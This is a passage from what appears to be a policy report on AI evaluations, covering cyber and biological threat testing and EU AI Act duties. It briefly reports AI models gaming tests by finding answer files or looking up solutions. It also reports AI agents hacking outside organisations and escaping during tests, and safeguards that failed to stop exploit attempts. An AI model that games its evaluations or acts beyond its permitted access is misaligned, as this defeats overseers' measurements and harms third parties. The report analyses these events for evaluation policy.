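Some members varied the test. The judge's instructions made it work out the type of each task, which the testers already knew, so the French team wrote a version without that step and added a question about failed tool calls. South Korea's team ran one model at eleven levels of temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and found no significant effect on safety.

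Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on the hacking tasks. They all started with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each varied part of the setup. This time, one model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes for either model.

That last result could easily have become a bad standard. UK AISI warned at the time that more capable models might make better use of a larger token budget. In its mid-2026 post *More compute, more capability*, it reported that raising the compute limit changes both measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to advance. If the network had fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens in 2025, every member that followed it might now be underestimating new models.

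The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the hacking tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores, and any institute that copied the set-up would have had the same problem.

### American and British tests before release

All three exercises used models that were already available. The United States and Britain went further in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Officials described both tests as joint, including in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. (NIST is the American standards agency that houses the US institute.)

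The US and UK institutes' "joint" testing of Claude consisted of "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). On biology, they published only the American results, so outsiders could not check whether the two governments had reached the same conclusion about Claude's abilities. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on o1 that the institutes had tested "a version" of the model, but it left out their results. If two institutes receive versions from different weeks, their scores may differ because the model changed.

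Both institutes continued testing the same systems in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that each evaluated several versions of the company's filters against jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before deployment. Each institute had its own agreement with Anthropic, so the testing was more parallel than joint. The two also wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test logs, which NAAIMES recommends. But parallel testing depends on both governments getting the model in time, and the US government's reported request to hold new models back from British testers has put that in doubt.

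### What the network has agreed so far

The network's output in 2026 has been written guidance. In February it published areas of consensus, including that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. Without a common template, one institute may leave out a setting that would explain why another got a different result.

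The July guidance is more detailed, but it covers only automatically scored tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out agents, safeguard tests and uplift studies, so for Heron it would help with a set of chemistry questions but much less with the tests closest to real misuse. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members plan to work on agents next, but it doesn't announce a fourth joint exercise.

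Members also have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement. The two aims can coincide, but other members have reason to check that a method the Americans propose is also the best one.

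### What to fix and what to vary

Developers can cite the pilot as evidence for a common method. Three competent teams tested the same unchanged model on public questions, and their scores still differed by up to 6.5 points in maths and 9.4 in reading. Tests of hacking agents involve many more choices, so the results could well differ by more.

But the pilot is also good evidence for testing more than once, because the teams found the scoring problem by comparing separate results. If all three had used Singapore's original program, they might all have reported about 90%, and their agreement would have looked reassuring.

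Suppose each institute has a 10% chance of making a serious scoring error. If two institutes write their own programs, exactly one of them will be wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the mismatch will give both reason to look for the cause. Both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they share one program, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and they will have no warning because their scores match. A third result also helps, because with only the American and Singaporean scores, the teams would have known something was wrong but not where to look first.

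Replication can still miss errors, because teams tend to look for bugs when their result is the odd one out, and an error that happens to produce agreement can survive. The network suggested that institutes register their methods before testing, which would help. Replication also takes a lot of work. The pilot took three teams parts of two months, with weekly meetings, and Australia needed experts from five outside organisations for its part in the second exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institutes were able to share all their questions and logs because the pilot's benchmarks were public, but many tests for biological or cyber threats won't be.

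The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the institutes could find the error only by testing the same model on the same questions and keeping records detailed enough to compare. If Singapore had run a different maths test, nobody could have said whether 89.9% was a mistake.

A standard for Heron should therefore fix the model version and what counts as success, and have testers record whatever they need to explain a disagreement. Besides the basics of any test report, this includes the prompts, the token limit and the service that runs the model, because NAAIMES warns that different providers can run the same model with materially different capabilities. Common definitions matter just as much. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, notes that standards bodies use vocabularies that only partly overlap, which makes results hard to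 compare across borders.

Each government could then run Heron once with common settings and once with its own best effort. Suppose all three find about 20 flaws with the common settings, and their best efforts find 45, 60 and 89. The similar results with common settings would be evidence that the three are measuring the same thing. The differences between their best efforts would come from skill and effort, and a standard that removed those differences would lose the most important result.

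The score of 89 should count for most, because a genuine high score shows that the model has the ability, while a low one may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Governments would first have to rule out cheating, since models sometimes find answer files left in the test environment or look up solutions online. With safeguards, the weakest result should count for most. If Heron's filters hold in English but fail in Korean, a criminal would use Korean, and only a tester who went beyond the common English test would have found the failure.

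## How biological and cyber threat tests work, and when another country can reuse the results

Governments gain most from accepting each other's results when a test is expensive to repeat. Tests of biological and cyber threats range from questions that software marks automatically to a summer of supervised laboratory work. The slowest tests produce the results that another government would most like to reuse, but the developer may have released a better model by the time those results are available.

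### Biology questions and written plans

The simplest biology tests are sets of expert questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By late 2025 the best models' biology score was about 1.6 times that of the experts, or about 61% (0.38 × 1.6).

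Once a question set exists, testing another model takes mostly computer time. The specialists who write the questions and provide the human baseline are the expensive part. An expert who spends 15 to 30 minutes on each question needs 70 to 140 hours to answer 280 of them.

Planning tasks are harder, because the model has to write complete instructions for a laboratory procedure. AISI uses an AI judge to score these plans from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the plan lacks at least one essential component. AISI has also checked selected plans in a real laboratory, so it occasionally needs scientists and laboratory space.

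Planning tasks become uplift studies when people write the plans. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are not probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group succeeded, about 34% of the AI group did, not 47%. If half of the internet group succeeded, about 82% of the AI group did. A second government therefore needs both groups' success rates as well as the ratio.

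Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a larger study in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 novices, eight sets of tasks and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, but the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. A capability evaluation can therefore overstate what a novice would get out of a model, at least until novices learn to use it better.

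All of these tasks happen on a screen. Someone who wants to make a virus also has to keep cells alive, avoid contaminating samples and notice when something has gone wrong.

### A summer in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with that part of the work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

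The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that model how someone could make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives and a list of available materials, but no instructions. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is only weak evidence that AI gave no uplift, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first success rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

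The trial was large enough to detect the difference its designers expected, between a 40.4% success rate with AI and 18.8% without. But at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures mostly favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

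Mid-2025 models probably didn't give these novices a very large advantage, but they may have given them a modest one. A government that cited the comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% as proof of safety would be claiming much more than the trial can support.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. This is also an elicitation problem, but here the participants themselves failed to bring out the model's full ability. Someone with more practice might have done better with the same model.

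Few governments will want to repeat this trial, which took about 22,600 hours of participants' time (153 people attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions). It needed a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels, as well as ethics approval, safety training and staff who could assess samples without knowing which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and two charitable funders paid for the trial through grants. They advised on the design but had no authority over it.

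The trial's result is consistent with earlier research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, that found no statistically significant uplift in planning biological attacks. The review also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. If so, the people who gain most from AI may be those who have laboratory skills but lack the knowledge, and a trial of complete novices would not reveal that.

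Little evidence from human trials has been published on the newest models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either an early version of its Beam model or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, citing the small sample and one significant outlier, but these only make it uncertain whether there is uplift. Comparing two models also can't show whether either is better than a search engine. The company says it has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

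### Hacking challenges and a simulated network

Cyber tests are easier to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. UK AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks include working out how a program works without its source code and breaking into websites. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks.

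Building these tests takes security experts, and running them takes a lot of computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used results from 71 challenges, with five attempts per model on each challenge and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. One model could therefore use up to 17.75 billion tokens (71 × 5 × 50 million), although many attempts will end sooner.

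A challenge of this kind tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. UK AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network for models to attack. It is called "The Last Ones" and has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

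Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so the whole test could use up to a billion. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the range in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

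The increase from three to six successes is, on its own, weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The result on the second range makes a real improvement much more likely, but a government with only the two scores on "The Last Ones" could not safely conclude that the newer version was better.

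How much the difference matters also depends on whether the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so for an attacker who can keep trying, a 30% success rate is almost as useful as 60%. On a well-monitored network, the early failures might alert the defenders.

UK AISI acknowledges that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside testing company Irregular, found that OpenAI's model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in various targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Even a perfect score on "The Last Ones" would therefore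 not show whether a model could break into a well-defended bank.

Cyber tests can be much faster than laboratory trials. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published joint results a week later. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) had finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes called their assessment preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

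Unlike a laboratory trial, a cyber range can be copied, so governments could share the test as well as the result. A second institute could run the simulated network on its own computers, but it would still need staff who can operate the range, plenty of computing power and a secure environment with no route to real networks.

### When a result answers somebody else's question

Suppose Britain has tested Heron for biological and hacking threats and sends its report to Canada. Whether Canada can use the results depends first on which threats it is worried about.

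An uplift study needs a baseline, and testers choose different ones. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet of 2025. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with that of the tools available in 2021. Reflection compared its model with a rival's. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with a search engine, 15% with Kimi K3 and 16% with Heron. Heron's uplift is 11 percentage points over the search engine and one point over Kimi K3. If Britain reports only the uplift over Kimi K3, Canada can't calculate the uplift over the search engine.

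Both comparisons are legitimate. A government deciding whether to allow one more model on the market might care about the one-point difference, because criminals can already use Kimi K3. A government estimating the total danger from AI needs the 11-point difference. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each release may look harmless while the total danger keeps rising.

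"Novice" has no fixed meaning either. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which could include a biology graduate whom the trial would have excluded. If Canada is mainly concerned about such graduates, it can't rely only on Britain's result for complete beginners.

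Thresholds cause a similar problem in cyber tests. The highest of OpenAI's three cyber tiers covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A test on an undefended range can't show that a model has reached this tier, but it could be enough for a country whose threshold is the ability to take over a small, poorly protected company. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Another government could use the evidence behind that decision without adopting OpenAI's definition.

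Detailed results are therefore easier to reuse than pass-or-fail verdicts. If Britain reports that Heron completed 24 of 32 steps on average, Canada can apply its own threshold, whereas a report only that Heron "passed" would leave Canada having to accept Britain's threshold.

What another government can learn from a test also depends on whether safeguards were on. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards. A government can use such a result to judge what someone could do after stealing a model or getting round its filters, but not what an ordinary customer could do. To judge the risk from customers, it needs a figure like the one in OpenAI's *path to astra*, which says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

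Even this figure may not apply to every user, because OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk. Britain would have to specify in its report on Heron what kind of account the testers used. If the developer gives Canadian customers different filters, Canada could reuse the capability result but would need a new safeguard test.

The computing budget can matter just as much. In its measure of hacking ability, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time, but says this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time without it. The limited score is better for following a trend, but the unlimited one is more useful for deciding what safeguards a model needs.

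Some budgets can't be converted into one another. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of simulated networks, gave models 500 rounds of interaction. One round may use a few hundred tokens or many thousands, so nobody can say in advance whether 500 rounds is more or less than 100 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest reporting performance across a wide range of budgets, which would make results much easier to reuse. Suppose Britain reports that Heron finds 20 of the 100 flaws with 2.5 million tokens per program and 60 with 50 million. If Canada is worried about attackers with a budget of 10 million tokens per program, it knows only that the number is probably between 20 and 60. With the full curve, Canada could read off the number. The curve would also show the range of what attackers could do, from poorly funded criminals at the low end to a government or a rich criminal group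 at the high end.

But the curve applies only to one way of running the test. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was right. Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark in that experiment, so a country that allows only one answer can't compare its results with theirs just by matching the number of tokens.

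The hardest problem to fix is that the model changes. Mythos Preview improved between April and May without getting a new name. This especially affects laboratory trials because they take so long. Participants in the Hong trial started with models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 came out when they had about two weeks left. The researchers published in February 2026, six months after the last session.

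Medical research has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Biological uplift trials don't have to take as long, but a government that insists on the most realistic evidence will usually get evidence about an older model.

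Old results are useful when they show danger. If an earlier version of Heron helped novices in the laboratory, Canada can reasonably assume that the current version does too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. Canada learns much less about the current version from a finding that the earlier one didn't help. OpenAI similarly treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Under mutual recognition, countries could accept a finding of danger until somebody disproves it, but accept a reassuring finding only for a fixed period.

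### Public tests go stale, and secret tests are hard to check

Anyone can inspect and repeat a common test if its questions are public, but the questions can also end up in a model's training data.

Having test solutions in a model's training data can change a country's decision about the model. Suppose Heron could solve 40 of the 100 hacking tasks without having seen any solutions, but its training data included solutions to 30 of them. If it gets all 30 right and solves 40% of the other 70, it will score 58. A country with a threshold of 50 would then require extra safeguards that the model may not need. On a safeguard test the error would be more dangerous, because a model that has learned to refuse 30 requests it saw in training will look safer than it is.

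People can find the answers too. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues discovered that questions from two public benchmarks were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data for one benchmark early. Participants could find very few of the other's questions, so the researchers kept it and asked participants not to look at the answers. The study also included private benchmarks, so it didn't depend entirely on these two.

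One solution is to keep writing new questions. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 software flaws from after 2023, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built an internal evaluation called "ExploitBench (June-August 2026)" to answer the objection that models may have seen older flaws in training. New flaws solve that problem for a while, but they make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. The shared name is a smaller problem, because a government given a score "on ExploitBench" would have to ask which test the developer means.

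The other solution is secrecy. AISI keeps its biology questions private and does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse. This protects the test, and in biology it may also protect the public. But a country that has never seen the questions can't check whether they are good or whether they match the threat it worries about.

Close allies can avoid some of this. UK AISI and CAISI used both public and private benchmarks in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and published the results under both names. Governments that can't exchange secret tests could at least run public ones alongside them and share both scores. Suppose Heron and a rival both score 60 on a public test, but on Britain's secret test Heron scores 55 and the rival 30. Canada would then have reason to suspect that the rival had trained on the public questions, even without seeing the secret ones. It couldn't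 be sure, because the rival may be worse at whatever the secret test covers.

If countries used a common method but each kept its own questions secret, their tests would probably stay useful longer than a single public test, because a developer that trained its model for one country's questions could still fail another's.

### What China tests for

China's national standard for generative AI services mostly covers prohibited content rather than biological or cyber threats. Testers ask a service questions from set banks, and the service has to reach fixed pass rates. Developers therefore know in advance what kind of questions to expect and what counts as passing, and many of them want the same predictability from Western governments.

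Biological and cyber tests have to look at the worst answers as well as the average, because an attacker needs only one that works. Refusing 98 of 100 prohibited requests may be acceptable if the other two produce an offensive paragraph, but it is much less acceptable if they produce a workable plan for a biological weapon.

Some Chinese experts now want tests for those dangers as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-hosted World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for developers or regulators to set capability thresholds in advance. A researcher from Beijing and one from Cambridge University led the work, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

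The report calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", which is close to what OpenAI has asked for. But the World Internet Conference says the report does not represent any country's position. Unlike the national standard, it is advice that a Chinese developer can ignore.

For now, China and the West would learn little from each other's required tests. British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. A test for prohibited content could easily miss this. A Chinese regulator could not use the British and American results to determine whether the model produces content that China bans. To sell Heron in both places, its developer would need both kinds of test.

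## The European Union's testing duties for general-purpose models

To sell Heron in the European Union, its developer must assess the model's dangers even if no government asks to test it. The EU's AI Act legally requires this assessment for any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", whereas Britain relies on agreements and the White House on a voluntary framework. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale. The effect on the market can come from the model's wide use or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

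The Act leaves the testing method mostly open. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details. The Code is voluntary. A developer can use it to show that it complies with the Act, but following the Code is not conclusive proof. Suppose Heron's developer has signed it.

### What the developer must do before release

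The developer first writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before Heron goes on sale and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

It then identifies Heron's risks. It has to look for some of them itself, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure, but four are compulsory for every model:

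- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems
- harmful manipulation of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

A hacking test made for the US government would therefore cover only one of the four risks. For each risk, the developer must also describe how the harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity, though a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

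The developer chooses its own evaluations. The Code gives examples, from question sets to uplift studies, but it prescribes no questions, number of attempts or pass mark. It does require testers to bring out at least as much of Heron's ability as the relevant criminals could, and to test it with tools that match those customers are likely to give it. If a criminal group could make ten attempts per program, a score of 20 from single attempts would not be enough. The testers should have a version with the fewest safeguards, money for repeat runs and, for most risks, at least 20 business days. They must also test the safeguards.

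Outside evaluators must test Heron too, with adequate access and time. They need expertise in the risk and good information security, and must be financially independent of the developer and outside its control. The developer may do without them if Heron is similar to a model already assessed, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and must justify the lack of outside evaluators to the AI Office.

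Some exception of this kind is probably necessary, because a strict rule would let a shortage of testers block every release. But a developer could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that its search had failed. An early draft went further than the final Code and, as The Decoder reported, named the AI Office as one of the bodies that could test models before deployment.

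Next, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that Heron has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer can't release Heron until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again.

However, the developer sets the tiers itself. It might require stronger filters once Heron finds 50 of the 100 flaws in ten attempts, while a rival might wait until its own model finds 80. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their choices. The EU's signatories therefore follow the same procedure without sharing a threshold, so a buyer could not assume that two models that had completed the procedure were equally safe.

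Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a model report. It contains the reasons for going ahead, the evaluation results, how testers elicited and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes any available reports from the outside evaluators. This information would be enough to explain many disagreements like the one between 20 and 89.

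The developer can submit the report to the AI Office as late as the day Heron goes on sale. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as a shorter one comes first. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so a slow review of the report can't hold up the release. The EU's rules can still delay Heron because the assessment takes time.

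### Lighter duties for similar models

A developer that releases a smaller or slightly altered model can skip some of this work. Suppose Heron has been through the whole process and its developer now wants to sell Heron Mini. The developer can treat Mini as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it foresees no materially different route to harm, Mini scores no higher than Heron on a set of quick, up-to-date benchmarks, and no known difference in design or safeguards would materially raise the risk. It then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If Mini qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update Mini's report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models.

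This saves work where a second full assessment would probably find little. It won't help with a new frontier model, which will usually beat its predecessor on at least one of the benchmarks. A developer also can't normally use a rival's closed model as the reference model, because the developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights.

Small benchmarks make the exemption less safe. Suppose that on a single attempt Heron finds 20% of flaws on average and Mini, unexpectedly, finds 25%. If each attempts 100 programs once, Mini will score no higher than Heron about one time in five by chance. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error but doesn't specify how wide. The reference model can also be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided there is no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so it may never have been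 assessed under these rules.

### Who signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list also included Cohere, whose chief executive accused the big American laboratories of forming a cartel. It did not include Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported that chapter, but that the copyright rules were an overreach and other requirements would harm innovation. According to the European Commission (2025), xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

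Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code is more specific than the Act, which has no equivalent to the 20-business-day guideline for evaluations. But the Act binds Meta whether it signs or not, and without the Code Meta has less guidance on what will satisfy the AI Office. The European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which it says will make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork.

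Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. The Act's larger fines, of up to 7% of turnover, are for other kinds of violation.

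The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and his firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests himself. In some requests, the office asked about security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

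In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission later asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By early December 2026, no AI Office evaluation, market restriction or fine under these rules had become public.

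The agents in these cases escaped during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers pre-deployment testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, in Italian).

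On that reading, Heron's developer could test carelessly for months without breaking the Act, as long as Heron never got out and the developer assessed it properly before the sale. The Code is stricter, because signatories promise to keep assessing risks throughout development. But if the narrow reading is right, the Commission may struggle to enforce that promise before a model reaches the market.

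The Commission is also under pressure from both sides. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that researchers and campaigners had urged it to use its powers early, and that Donald Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it fined Google under a different law. In November, another open letter called for the AI Office to move on from questions to evaluations, market removal and fines. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. This second demand seems to me the more important, because the EU can't fine a developer for a false report unless someone can tell that it is false.

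Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### One document for Brussels and California

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework offers a real case for judging developers' complaints about duplicated work. The document, published on 28 May 2026, is about 20 pages long and addresses both the EU Code and California's law on frontier models (OpenAI, 2026). Most of its main parts can be sorted by the law they address.

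| Part of OpenAI's framework | EU Code | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards and protection of model weights | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each model | Yes, as a "Model Report" | Yes, as a "Transparency Report" |
| Yearly review of the framework | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | Yes | No |
| Updates to model reports, considered every six months | Yes | No |
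| Exemption for similar models | Yes | No |
| Plan to correct any lapses | Yes | No |
| Oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland | Yes | No |
| Risk measured as over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No | Yes |
| Responsibility of OpenAI's American operating company | No | Yes |

Nearly all the technical work is in the shared rows. If OpenAI tests a model's hacking ability once, it can use the result in both reports. Apart from manipulation, the parts that serve only one law are mostly definitions, administration and follow-up after release. Some definitions also overlap, and OpenAI's description of loss of control draws on both sources. It includes an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which comes from the Code, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which comes from California's law.

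Like OpenAI, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has combined the EU Code with California's law. Its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on California's law and existing company policies.

This is fairly strong evidence that these two laws cause little duplicate testing. It doesn't cover the hours OpenAI's lawyers spent, or governments that want to run tests themselves. One document can serve both laws largely because both let the developer choose its tests and thresholds. If the EU and California each prescribed its own 100 programs, OpenAI would have to run both sets, even if it reported the results in one document. Letting developers choose their tests also makes it harder to compare their results.

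The overlap may also look larger than it is because the framework commits OpenAI to less than the Code requires. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies. The Code also requires measurable tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The published framework is only a summary for EU purposes, so the version that the AI Office receives may contain firmer commitments. If it doesn't, full compliance would add work rather than duplicate it, because California's law doesn't require those outside evaluations and manipulation tests.

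### Tests from elsewhere and European standards

The Code has no clause accepting a foreign institute's test in place of the EU's own requirements, but it does not exclude foreign evidence. Outside evaluators don't have to be European, so UK AISI could probably evaluate Heron if it met the conditions on expertise, independence and security. The developer could then include the British results in its model report. Signatories also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

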